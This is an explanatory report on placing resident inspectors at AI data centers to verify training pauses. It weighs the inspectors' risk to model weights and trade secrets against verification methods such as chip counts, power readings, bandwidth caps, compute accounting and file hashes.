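# Resident inspectors at AI data centers and the risk to trade secrets and model weights

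## What resident inspectors would check and what there is to steal

A resident inspector at an AI data center would be someone from outside the developer who works at the site continuously and checks whether the developer is keeping a promise about how it uses its computers. Here, that promise is a pause, a commitment to stop training new models or to stop making them larger. Several draft agreements on AI rely on resident inspectors, and nuclear power and banking already have outside examiners who question staff and inspect the premises. Applying the practice to AI is difficult because the data center also holds the developer's most valuable secrets, and the inspector would work closer to them than almost any other outsider.

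Developers have already announced pauses that an inspector could in principle check. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns basic abilities from a very large body of data. Anthropic wanted time to better align the model with human values and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Smaller research runs continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and Amodei warned that he would extend it if security had not improved enough by January. OpenAI had paused training of its latest models in September,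 and La Nación's *OpenAI frena el entrenamiento de sus modelos* quoted the company as saying that it would resume once it was confident of having additional safeguards.

In each case the company alone decides when the pause ends, and outsiders have only its word that the pause happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary hostile to Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the January start. It concedes that Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the schedule probably did change. That may satisfy an investor, but a rival laboratory or a foreign government deciding whether to hold back too would want more evidence. The UN advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) holds that self-reporting cannot replace external oversight. One form of external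 oversight would be an inspector stationed at the data center where the November run was due to start.

### What the inspector has to establish

The inspector would have to confirm that the chips the developer declared are in the building and that none of them is being used for forbidden work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways to detect the two corresponding violations, unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs.

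The easier claim to check is that the declared chips are present. An inspector counts the chips, compares serial numbers with the declared inventory and watches what leaves through the loading dock. A remote video tour would be cheaper, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that a developer could stage one more easily than a physical visit, for instance with synthetic footage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today but adds that inspections take much labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. A resident inspector would cover the time between visits but require even more labor.

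The claim that no forbidden work is under way would also be simple to check if a pause meant switching everything off. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort, in which states power down or disconnect their chips and inspectors from rival states confirm it. A shutdown would forfeit all the income those chips would have earned. Anthropic kept selling its products and running smaller experiments during its delay, and any developer would want to do the same, so an inspector has to pick out a forbidden training run among permitted jobs on the same machines. Wasil and colleagues doubt that a visit alone could do this, and think it would probably need chips that keep activity logs. Which outside signals might suffice is disputed.

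A resident inspector also cannot vouch for chips at other sites. Finding an undeclared site depends on satellites, customs records and whistleblowers. The problem grows if developers can split one training run across many small sites. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency.

Even so, seven of the eight proposals for international control of AI chips compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) call for on-site inspectors. Five call for tamper-proof cameras and four for verification mechanisms on the chips themselves.

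### The parts of a data center

An AI data center is a large industrial building filled with chips designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. Each server holds several chips, and the servers sit in racks, tall metal cabinets arranged in long rows. An inspector therefore counts chips by counting racks and opening a sample of them.

Cables and switches join the chips into a network. A large training run spreads one calculation over thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. Inference, or answering users' questions, usually needs only a small group of chips for each copy of the model. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would limit the speed of the connections between chips to make permitted inference distinguishable from prohibited training. It also provides for continuous on-site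 verification with in-person inspectors.

A data center uses electricity to run its chips and cool them. Wasil and colleagues explain that someone who can measure the energy reaching the site reasonably accurately can estimate roughly how many calculations the chips perform. Coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

The job scheduler is the program that assigns each piece of work to particular chips at particular times. Its records form a compute log of which jobs ran, where, when and for how long. Companies already keep such logs for their own purposes, and AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that giving inspectors read-only access to them would be simple. That may well be true, but the developer runs the scheduler, so an inspector who has only the log is still relying on the developer's self-reporting.

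Most of what is worth stealing in an AI data center is in its storage systems, which hold the training data, the finished weights and the checkpoints. Checkpoints are copies of partly trained weights that a training run saves at intervals in case it crashes.

Technicians, guards and operators staff a data center. The researchers who design the models mostly work elsewhere. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on data center security, doubts that this will change, saying in a talk that it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to the desert (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). An inspector confined to the data center would therefore work among people who know the building but not much about how the models work. AI Frontiers describes a broader role, in which inspectors would have access to company communications and the right to question employees about their research.

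### What there is to steal

Model weights are the most valuable target because they are the finished product. According to Thiergart, a thief gets very expensive work for free, can strip out the safety training, and can use the model for any purpose without the developer's control. But weights are enormous tables of numbers that nobody can memorize or copy down by hand, so a thief needs a storage device or a network connection, and guards and software can watch for both.

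Algorithmic secrets are a close second to model weights. They are the architecture, training recipes and code that let a rival build a similar model. Thiergart considers them much harder to secure than weights, since a secret may be only a couple of lines of code, and adds that they can speed up an adversary's research and help it plan sabotage. Their small size matters much more with an inspector than with a remote hacker, because a person who has legitimately seen a training recipe on a screen can leave with it memorized. Mathur reports that Anthropic has built highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect algorithmic secrets.

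Training data ranks third. Much of it comes from the public web, and the valuable rest, such as licensed collections or examples commissioned from experts, is bulky. But the recipe for mixing the data is short and belongs with the algorithmic secrets.

Customer data, meaning the questions and files that users send to the model, would hardly help anyone build a competing system, but it could be more valuable to an intelligence service than anything else in the data center. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for work involving personal, corporate and state secrets, and some of that work may run on the machines under inspection.

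The last item on the list is the site's own security layout, including camera positions, guard routines, network diagrams and faulty doors. It is the only secret on the list that a resident inspector can hardly avoid learning. It has no value for building a model, but it could help someone steal the other items or sabotage the site.

A rival company and a hostile state would have different priorities for theft. A company with its own chips and data gains most from algorithmic secrets, which it can use in its own models without leaving much trace, whereas selling access to stolen weights would invite discovery and a lawsuit. A state, which need not fear a lawsuit, may want the weights themselves, the customer data for espionage and the layout for sabotage. Thiergart expects the incentive for sabotage to rise steeply as AI systems take over more of AI research, even if China has caught up by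 then. In the race between developers, theft would mostly save time. Amodei, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A stolen lead of that length would be several times longer than the six-week pause the inspector came to check.

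### Who would employ the inspectors

How much a leak matters depends partly on the inspectorate, the body that employs the inspectors and holds what they collect.

A domestic regulator is the most familiar arrangement. According to UA.News' summary, Amodei's model is bank supervision, where the regulator's representatives work alongside the bank's staff. Secrets that reach such an inspector stay within the country, and the government can vet the inspector beforehand. The United States currently has no such regulator. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal rule specifically obliges AI companies to report safety incidents, that the Trump administration's new Super Intelligence Force is not a regulatory body, and that the main federal agency for testing AI has about $15 million a year, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart.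 More funding would not make a domestic inspectorate credible to rival countries. Beijing has little reason to believe an American agency's report that American companies have paused, and Washington would be just as skeptical of a Chinese agency's report.

An international body with staff from rival states would avoid that objection but raise another, since it may place nationals of a competing power inside the building. It would also struggle to hire the people best able to recognize a disguised training run. AMC Insights (2026) puts the pay of inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Those engineers would take a pay cut of at least roughly three quarters to become inspectors.

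Private assessors already examine AI companies, but they address different questions from those a resident inspector would. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a few small groups, mostly nonprofits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. It reports that nobody has settled who should fund them, what access they get or whom they report to. Some now work inside companies as embedded evaluators, judging safety practices. According to Tech Trenches, METR worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, but to measure how fast AI capabilities were improving.

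As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a resident inspection of a training pause anywhere, so every estimate of how much a resident inspector would learn or leak is an inference from other fields or from how data centers work. Of the many proposals, one of the latest is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a joint American, Chinese and European group. It describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and calls for more research and testing, along with talks with authorities and industry.

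### Assurance and exposure

Harack and colleagues call the central political problem the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state must be open to prove its compliance but believes that this openness will make it less secure. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defense and foreign policy publication, describes how this would work in a data center. To judge whether a training run stayed below an agreed limit, a monitor might ask for the chip inventory, then details of how the chips are connected and how busy they are, then the network traffic and finally the training workload itself. Each item makes cheating harder to hide, but the monitor could also learn how quickly a country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites support national security work and how a laboratory organizes its most valuable industrial process.

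The tradeoff also explains much of the disagreement about whether anyone could verify a pause now, because the answer depends on how much exposure is acceptable. AI Frontiers considers the tools ready and would give inspectors comprehensive visibility into a laboratory. Harack and colleagues judge that rules about data center computations are not verifiable today but could be after about five years of serious effort. They require any scheme to work even where the computers handle state secrets, so inspectors cannot simply be given the logs.

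Arms control negotiators have faced this problem before. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a ban would require on-site inspectors, who could also spy. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. According to the War on the Rocks essay, both figures were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not the result of technical calculations. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection.

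Because a resident inspector never leaves, the parties would no longer argue over the number of visits and would instead bargain over what the inspector may see. The INF treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, is one example of such a limit. Inspectors continuously monitored former missile factories from outside and could weigh and scan departing vehicles, but according to the draft AI treaty, they could not enter the trucks or the factories. A scanner at the gate can detect a missile by its size and weight, but a training run produces nothing that has to leave by truck, so perimeter monitoring of a data center would have to rely on indirect clues such as power draw, heat and network traffic.

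The War on the Rocks essay proposes a design rule called filterability. An inspection channel should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected party should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. According to the essay, nobody yet knows whether this can be done against a determined state. The essay also warns that as analysis software gets better at detecting hidden training runs, it can extract more from harmless-looking records, including those an inspectorate stored years earlier.

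### RAND's security levels

The risk an inspector adds depends on how well the site is already protected. The usual measure is a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. In Thiergart's summary, a developer at Security Level 1 can fend off amateurs, one at Level 3 can cope with more advanced criminal groups or with insiders, and Level 5 is for a developer that a state's cyber forces have made a priority target. In May 2025 she informally estimated that most frontier laboratories were completing Level 2 and moving toward Level 3, with some well below. That estimate is old for this field. Anthropic says it has since fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, but its security level can't be inferred from that count.

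Level 5 appears to be attainable for some purposes. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for sites that run finished models, which engineers could build now with proven technology such as one-way data links. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and the access restrictions are hard to reconcile with a permanent outside inspector. A capable state could probably steal the weights from a site near Level 3 without an inspector's help, so having an inspector there adds fairly little to its options. At a site near Level 5, most other routes are closed, and each person with access accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk.

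## The case that inspectors open a path to theft

Developers that aim for Level 5 want as few people as possible near their weights, and a resident inspector would be one more. The case against resident inspection is that this added risk outweighs the value of proving a pause. Nobody prominent seems to have published the argument in full. Its parts come from national-security analysts writing about spies, developers' security staff helping to draft rules for employees and suppliers, and authors worried about rival companies that rent space in the same building. Wasil and colleagues discuss inspectors and warn that states may find on-site inspections intrusive, but the concerns they name are privacy and sovereignty. The other sources apply to inspectors only by analogy, and the analogy is stronger at some steps of the argument than at others.

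### What the Gladstone report found

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, give the most alarming public account of data center security. The two brothers work at Gladstone AI, a firm that consults for the American government. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, and in November 2024 they toured a large AI data center with former special forces operators. Visitors would have found it hard to photograph the data halls, but one of the operators described an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could put a $2 billion facility out of action for at least six months.

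They watched a live demonstration in which hackers worked out the architecture of a small AI model using only the power consumption of the hardware running it. They consider it plausible that some states can extract weights directly from such emissions under certain conditions, and they believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab in the United States. Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that they also learned of an attack on a leading American company's AI data center in which the attackers stole intellectual property.

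Outsiders can check very little of this, because most of the sources are anonymous and the authors blacked out the details of the attacks. OpenAI told Perrigo in 2025 that the claims about its weaknesses already appeared outdated. Still, Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told him that Chinese attackers badly outmatch the defenders at American AI firms. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, also thinks Chinese intelligence services are very likely targeting American laboratories, and points out that secure data centers take years to build.

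Harris and Harris were writing about spies, employees and suppliers, but two of their positions are relevant to inspectors. They would give physical access only to cleared personnel, and they rule out any agreement that depends on trusting Beijing. They report that no national-security professional they spoke to takes cooperation with China or Russia on superintelligence seriously. They might accept an agreement that tamper-proof monitoring on the chips could enforce, but they considered such monitoring years away.

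They also advise assuming that Beijing already knows every algorithmic secret the American laboratories have. If so, a Chinese inspector could tell it little that is new, which weakens the case against inspectors. They answer that past leaks are a bad reason to let future discoveries leak. That seems right, since smaller research runs would continue through a pause and produce new secrets.

### Why a permanent post worries security staff

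The argument starts from the fact that a developer can end a pause whenever it likes but can't recall weights that someone else has copied. According to RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, the thief gains a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Harris and Harris add that the victim immediately loses its lead in pretraining, and may fall behind, because the thief still has its own discoveries and an unspent budget. Stolen weights normally lose value as newer models come out, so a pause would make a theft worse by keeping them near the frontier for longer.

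Security staff can tolerate less failure than inspectors can. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, points out that in ordinary security one successful breach defeats the defender, while in verification a cheater loses by being caught once. An inspectorate can therefore accept an inspector who misses things on most days, but a security chief can't accept one who is dishonest even occasionally.

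An irreversible loss can still be finite. Suppose, for illustration, that a resident inspector raised the chance of losing the weights by five percentage points, and that the loss would wipe out a six-month lead. The expected loss would be 0.05 × 6 months, or about nine days of lead. A developer might well accept that if the inspector's presence persuaded its rivals to pause too. Much of the disagreement about inspectors is about how powerful the next model will be. Harris and Harris think that superintelligence could give whoever controls it a permanent strategic advantage, and on that view even a five percent chance of losing that advantage is far too high.

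A person inside the building gets past many of the defenses against hackers. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose cutting the most sensitive systems off from all outside networks, which would stop a remote attacker but not someone standing beside the machines. They also note that makers of commercial AI chips don't intend their protections to stop physical attacks. Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief contributed to this preliminary draft, though the acknowledgments state that contributing does not imply endorsement.

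Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, also argue that a tenant or technician with "consistent access" to a shared data center could get around door locks, cameras and access records to plant a listening device or substitute an altered part. In these shared buildings, known as colocation data centers, several companies rent racks and use the same power, cooling and network connections. By Shah and Feldman's figures, colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centers and roughly a fifth of the world's computing capacity, so an American developer may be training a model inches from a Chinese tenant's servers. Technicians, many of them local contractors on short jobs, constantly swap servers.

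A resident inspector would also have consistent access, but the comparison with a tenant is imperfect. A tenant brings in its own equipment and works on it in private, whereas the developer knows who the inspector is, and guards can search the inspector at the door and follow them through the building. As remedies, Shah and Feldman suggest access standards, personnel screening and hardware vetting, and an inspector could comply with all three.

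A resident inspector also has time to learn which guards are careless and which doors stick, whereas a visiting inspector sees only one shift, with staff on their best behavior. The draft SL5 standard lets only people in its highest vetting category enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and always in pairs. Everyone else, including vendors, needs a continuous escort from that category and a log of everything they do. An inspector could enter on the same terms, but staffing a single escort position around the clock, 168 hours a week, would take more than four full-time employees from the most trusted group on the site.

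Arms control history also gives opponents some grounds to question whether inspectors need a permanent post. AMC Insights found that international inspectorates have used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other directly. It suggests a similar approach for AI, relying mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with on-site inspections as a backup.

If an international inspectorate employs a rival state's nationals, the risk they pose is harder to defend against than the risks from access and time. Ordinary vetting looks for foreign ties, and these inspectors have them by design. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting is good enough even for a developer's own employees. They plan for adversaries who can commit the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion to an operation, a budget far larger than an inspector's salary.

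The last step in the case is that the inspectors' records would be a tempting target even if every inspector were honest. Chip inventories, floor plans, power readings and photographs would end up in an office that the developer doesn't guard, perhaps beside the same records from its competitors. Harris and Harris already worry that municipal files and freedom-of-information requests could expose details that matter to a site's security. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems.

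### Routes of loss

A dishonest or compromised inspector could cause a loss in five general ways, and they reach different secrets.

| Route | What it involves | Secrets within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Observation and memory | Seeing or hearing something and recalling it later | Algorithmic secrets; site layout |
| Copying | Taking files out on a device or over a network | Weights, checkpoints, training data, customer data, code |
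| Tampering | Altering or replacing equipment | Whatever passes through that equipment, possibly including weights |
| Misuse of credentials | Using an account or pass beyond its purpose, or lending it to someone | Whatever the account or pass opens |
| Mapping | Recording the layout, routines and weak points | Site layout, and indirectly anything a later attack could reach |

Of the ways an inspector could steal secrets, observation needs the least equipment. Researchers who spoke to Harris and Harris generally thought that some single ideas could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an idea to another in ten minutes. In a report on protecting algorithmic insights, RAND considers them harder to protect than weights but adds that practical steps can cut the risk substantially. An inspector skilled enough to recognize a disguised training run can also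 recognize a valuable idea.

Developers can do more about copying than about other routes to theft. IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" because they take up terabytes, and the draft SL5 standard would physically limit how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Checkpoints may be the weak point. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that existing standards don't adequately cover access to the systems that store them. NIST, the American standards agency, has since drafted its own survey of threats and gaps, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026).

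Tampering is harder to rule out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says the main American standard for tamper-resistant hardware was not written with state attackers explicitly in mind. It cites leading firms' estimates that protection against such attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop. A pause that began now would probably have to rely on guards and escorts instead.

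The danger from an inspector's credentials depends on what the account can access. A read-only account for the compute log exposes only the log. An account on the management network, which operators use to control and update the machines, could expose far more, and an inspector has no obvious need for one. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise of that network can spread across the whole cluster.

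Mapping a site can make later theft easier, even though nothing is stolen in the process. Harris and Harris describe how an adversary could sabotage a well-protected site, wait for the developer to move its work somewhere less secure in order to keep up, and steal the weights there. They concede that this depends on the developer being in a race. A developer that isn't racing can lock its weights in storage and wait for repairs, and it would have much less reason to move during a pause that all sides observed.

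### RAND's design for sealed data centers

The August 2026 RAND design shows how far engineers can go in closing these routes. It divides the data center into strictly separated partitions, with one-way data links at the boundaries, so that breaking into one does not open the rest. The rules for exchanges between partitions are "formally verified", meaning engineers have proved mathematically that they behave as specified. The design also leaves out any feature the site doesn't strictly need, so that attackers have fewer functions to misuse. It is meant to protect the weights, the algorithms and users' data from theft and alteration.

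Such designs try to exclude people, among other things. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), by a RAND researcher and a security consultant, describes a similar exercise. The two listed the steps a secure AI data center must carry out, aggressively cut the unnecessary ones, and settled on fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs and "minimal on-site presence".

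The RAND design could hardly accommodate an inspector with access to the whole building, but it might accommodate one with a more limited role. Converting such a site to training would presumably require replacing its fixed software and perhaps much of its hardware. Inspectors could examine the building before it opened and then watch the entrances for new equipment, without going near the partition that holds the weights. However, sites equipped for training are the bigger worry for a pause, and RAND recommends its design only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

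Strong security may require some outside inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that keeping weights in a few known places may be the only way to monitor how a model is used, since copies elsewhere could run unobserved. Another party would need to be able to verify that security, including its protection against insiders. A developer that admitted no outsiders could not show a rival that its weights had stayed where it claimed.

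### If the inspector cannot reach the weights

Suppose the inspector may visit the loading dock, the electrical rooms and an office, but never the data halls, and has no account on the developer's systems. The inspector then couldn't copy weights or tamper with the AI chips unless the guards failed or an employee helped, and would be unlikely to overhear research secrets because few researchers work at the site. The point about network defenses becomes a much weaker argument about theft, although someone who can reach power or cooling equipment could still do a great deal of damage.

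A resident inspector in the gatehouse still has time to learn the guards' habits. Inspectors from rival countries also remain a concern, mainly because they could learn the site layout. The risk from records may even grow, because an inspector who sees less in person has to rely more on measurements. The power demonstration that Harris and Harris watched suggests that detailed readings can reveal secrets, though it involved only a small model.

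Opponents can reply that confinement has to hold every day for years, and that inspectors will keep asking for more access whenever a reading looks odd. That is a fair objection to a badly written agreement. But the argument that the harm can't be undone is much weaker when the inspector is confined, because a developer can change its guard rotas, move its cameras and repair a faulty door after the inspector leaves. It can't easily move its power lines or rebuild its walls, though a determined state may already have learned about those from satellite images and planning records.

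## The case that inspectors can work without seeing weights or code

Inspectors with no access to model weights would be of little use to a thief, but supporters of this kind of inspection hold that they could still verify a pause for a rival. Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Someone inside the building can count those chips, see which cables join them and read how much electricity they use without knowing what the chips are calculating. Wasil and colleagues describe a form of limited access that would let inspectors tell that no unauthorized training run was under way without seeing exactly which tasks the chips were performing.

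How much the inspector has to see depends on the claim to be checked.

| Claim | What the inspector must see | What the inspector need not see |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are all present | Serial numbers on a sample of chips, seals, camera footage of racks and exits | Anything running on the chips |
| The chips are idle | Power and cooling readings, backup generators | Stored files, records of earlier work |
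| The chips only serve customers | Cabling, speed of the links between groups of chips, volume of traffic leaving the site, compute logs | Users' questions and the answers, weights, code |
| No run exceeds a compute limit | Number of chips and hours for each job, total power as a cross-check | The model's design and training data |
| No hidden cluster exists | Chip sales and shipping records, satellite images, data from the power grid | Anything in a declared data center beyond its chip count |

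### Counting and sealing the chips

The developer declares how many AI chips it has, of which types and in which racks. The inspector then checks a random sample, because checking every chip would disrupt the site. A random sample is likely to reveal a large shortfall. If 5 percent of the declared chips were missing, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. If only 0.1 percent were missing, the same sample would probably include none of them. But at a site with 100,000 chips, 0.1 percent is only 100 chips, far too few for a large training run.

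Serial numbers are easy to copy, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that they would not stop a determined cheater. It also describes chips that hold a secret key and use it to prove their identity. Many AI chips already have something similar, but it is unclear whether the keys would withstand an attack by a state with physical access to the chip.

A count can be out of date an hour later, so inspectors also need seals and cameras. Wasil and colleagues' main precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors put uniquely numbered seals on nuclear material and check on later visits whether anyone has tampered with them. An inspector at a data center could put similar seals on rack doors and network cabinets, and install cameras that show whether anyone removes, adds or alters a chip. Technicians would break many of these seals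 for innocent reasons, because they open racks all the time to replace failed parts. A resident inspector could watch each repair and fit a new seal, while a visiting inspector would find dozens of broken seals, with repair tickets to explain them.

*Mechanisms to Verify* advises governments to guard against undeclared sites by tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for the sites themselves, because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced chips. By its figures, a hidden cluster of 5,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, would draw about 6.5 megawatts. It cites an estimate of roughly 500 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, so a cluster that small would not stand out.

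*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer-reviewed, proposes checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction. This would work best for new chips. Millions of AI chips were already in use in November 2024, when MIRI's researchers wrote that they knew of no central record of where those chips were.

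### Power and cooling

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so the inspector can check the power meter against the flow and temperature of the cooling water. The power and cooling readings are most useful for confirming that chips are idle. *Mechanisms to Verify* puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. If a site of that size draws only a few megawatts, nearly all its chips must be off or doing very little. The inspector also has to check the backup generators and any other on-site supply, because the developer could use them to run chips without the electricity passing through the meter.

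Power readings can also reveal undeclared chips if the site uses more electricity than its declared equipment should need. The comparison is harder to make where a site mixes old chips with newer, more efficient ones, or AI chips with ordinary servers.

Recognizing a training run from its electricity use is much harder. Wasil and colleagues call energy monitoring plausible in theory but unproven in practice. As a precedent, they cite economic research that compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption to check whether the growth was exaggerated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a climate simulation can draw steady, heavy power just as training does, and that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting training this way.

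Detection also depends on the size of the training run. The same paper's example is BLOOM, a 2022 language model that used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training. A site drawing 130 megawatts uses about 3.1 million kilowatt-hours a day, so a run like BLOOM's would add roughly a tenth of one percent, which normal daily variation would hide. A frontier run is far larger and would be much easier to detect.

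### Network layout and bandwidth

An inspector may learn more from wiring than from power use. In a large training run, each group of chips works on its own share of the data and calculates a correction for every weight in the model. Each group's corrections, called gradients, have to be combined with one another's before the groups can continue. A group that serves customers needs only to receive questions and send answers.

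*Mechanisms to Verify* works out the difference for Llama 3.1, a model from Meta with 405 billion weights, running on groups of 128 chips. The gradients take up two bytes per weight, and each group has to send a full set every 6.2 seconds:

- Training: 405 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second.
- Serving customers: 40,000 tokens per second × 17 bits per token ≈ 85 kilobytes per second. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

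Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much communication between groups as serving customers does. An agreement could use this gap by leaving the connections within each group fast and capping the connections between groups. The inspector would then check the cables and switches, and cameras would show whether anyone had added a link, all without access to the traffic.

The real gap is smaller, because researchers have found ways to train with much less communication. The paper allows for these methods by assuming that each exchange is a hundred times smaller and happens a hundred times less often, which lowers the requirement to about 13 megabytes per second. It suggests a cap of 125 kilobytes per second, which is enough for text but would slow even this low-communication training by a factor of about 100.

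A single isolated group of chips could still train a model. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice, 128 chips perform about 4.4 × 10²¹ operations a day. They would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk. A group this small could run experiments during a pause but could not complete a large training run.

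The cap would be inconvenient. Loading the Llama model through it would take about 75 days, so the paper suggests a physical switch that opens a fast connection periodically, perhaps once every 48 hours. A resident inspector could be there each time someone used it. A hidden radio link as fast as a good phone connection would defeat the cap, so the paper suggests enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Images and video need more bandwidth than text, so a developer that sells them would lose business or need a higher cap. The paper's figures are meant as an illustration, and better methods of distributed training could make the cap useless.

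### Compute logs and missing hours

A compute log is useful to an inspector even if it lists each job only by number. Hardware-Level Governance points out that cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw, mainly to bill their customers. It also describes a proposal in which a cloud company would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code.

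An inspector can instead work out how much chip time the log leaves unexplained, a method researchers call compute accounting. This lets the inspector check whether enough hours are left for a forbidden run, without having to find one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a site has 100,000 chips. Over a day they provide 100,000 × 24 = 2.4 million chip-hours. The log accounts for 2.2 million, so 200,000 are missing, as if about 8,300 chips had been busy all day with something that nobody recorded. With the same chips as before, the missing hours would allow

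200,000 × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.9 × 10²³ operations a day.

At that rate, a hidden run would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 35 days, which the inspector has learned without seeing any weights or code.

With a gap of this size, a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations would take 35 days, so it could finish within a pause as long as the six-week delay that Anthropic announced. The run would take a year if the unexplained time fell to about 19,000 chip-hours a day, or 0.8 percent of the total. The gap would matter less if the agreement covered only frontier models. Wasil and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2024 at about 10²⁵ operations, and Hardware-Level Governance gives a doubling time of roughly six months. After two years of such growth, the largest runs would use 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take about 18 months with the unexplained chip-hours.

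Most missing hours would have an ordinary explanation, such as broken chips or jobs waiting to start. An inspector can partly check these explanations against the power meter. If 8,300 chips were switched off, a site that normally draws 130 megawatts should draw about 11 megawatts less. If they were idle, the drop would be smaller, because idle chips still use some power. If the reading hasn't fallen at all, the inspector has a reason to ask questions. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly burdensome responses to ambiguous findings, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, then limited use of more intrusive checks, and finally a temporary shutdown of the cluster. A resident inspector can often start by walking to the racks to see whether they are running.

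Compute accounting is also harder because training runs often repeat calculations to save memory. A run that the developer declares as 10²⁵ operations may actually take 1.5 × 10²⁵, and an inspector who can't see how the job works will find it hard to tell legitimate repetition from hidden extra work.

### Fingerprints of files

Inspectors can tell from a log that a job ran, but not which model it produced. A hash, a short fingerprint that a standard program calculates from a file, can help identify the model. The widely used SHA-256 turns a file of any size, including 810 gigabytes of weights, into 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to reconstruct the file from its fingerprint or to make another file with the same one.

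On the first day of a pause, the developer could save a checkpoint of every model in training and give the inspector only the hashes. When training resumes, the developer would show that its starting file has the same hash, which would prevent it from passing off a secretly improved model as the saved one. Because the developer could still keep an improved model without disclosing it, the hashes are useful only alongside the chip and power checks.

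Hashes protect large files better than small ones. If the file is a short list of training settings, an inspector could hash likely versions until one matches the developer's hash. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

A bigger difficulty is deciding whose machine should calculate the hash, because the developer's own computer could hash an old file while the chips work on a new one. *Mechanisms to Verify* describes a secure processor next to each AI chip that could compare the chip's memory with the declared log, but estimates that such hardware would take two to five years to develop.

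### What inspectors could start now

Wasil and colleagues think the expertise for data center inspections already exists and that governments mainly need to decide which standards to check. They believe chips that report their own misuse need more research. Harack and colleagues similarly find that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, but that verifying others would require major investment in new equipment.

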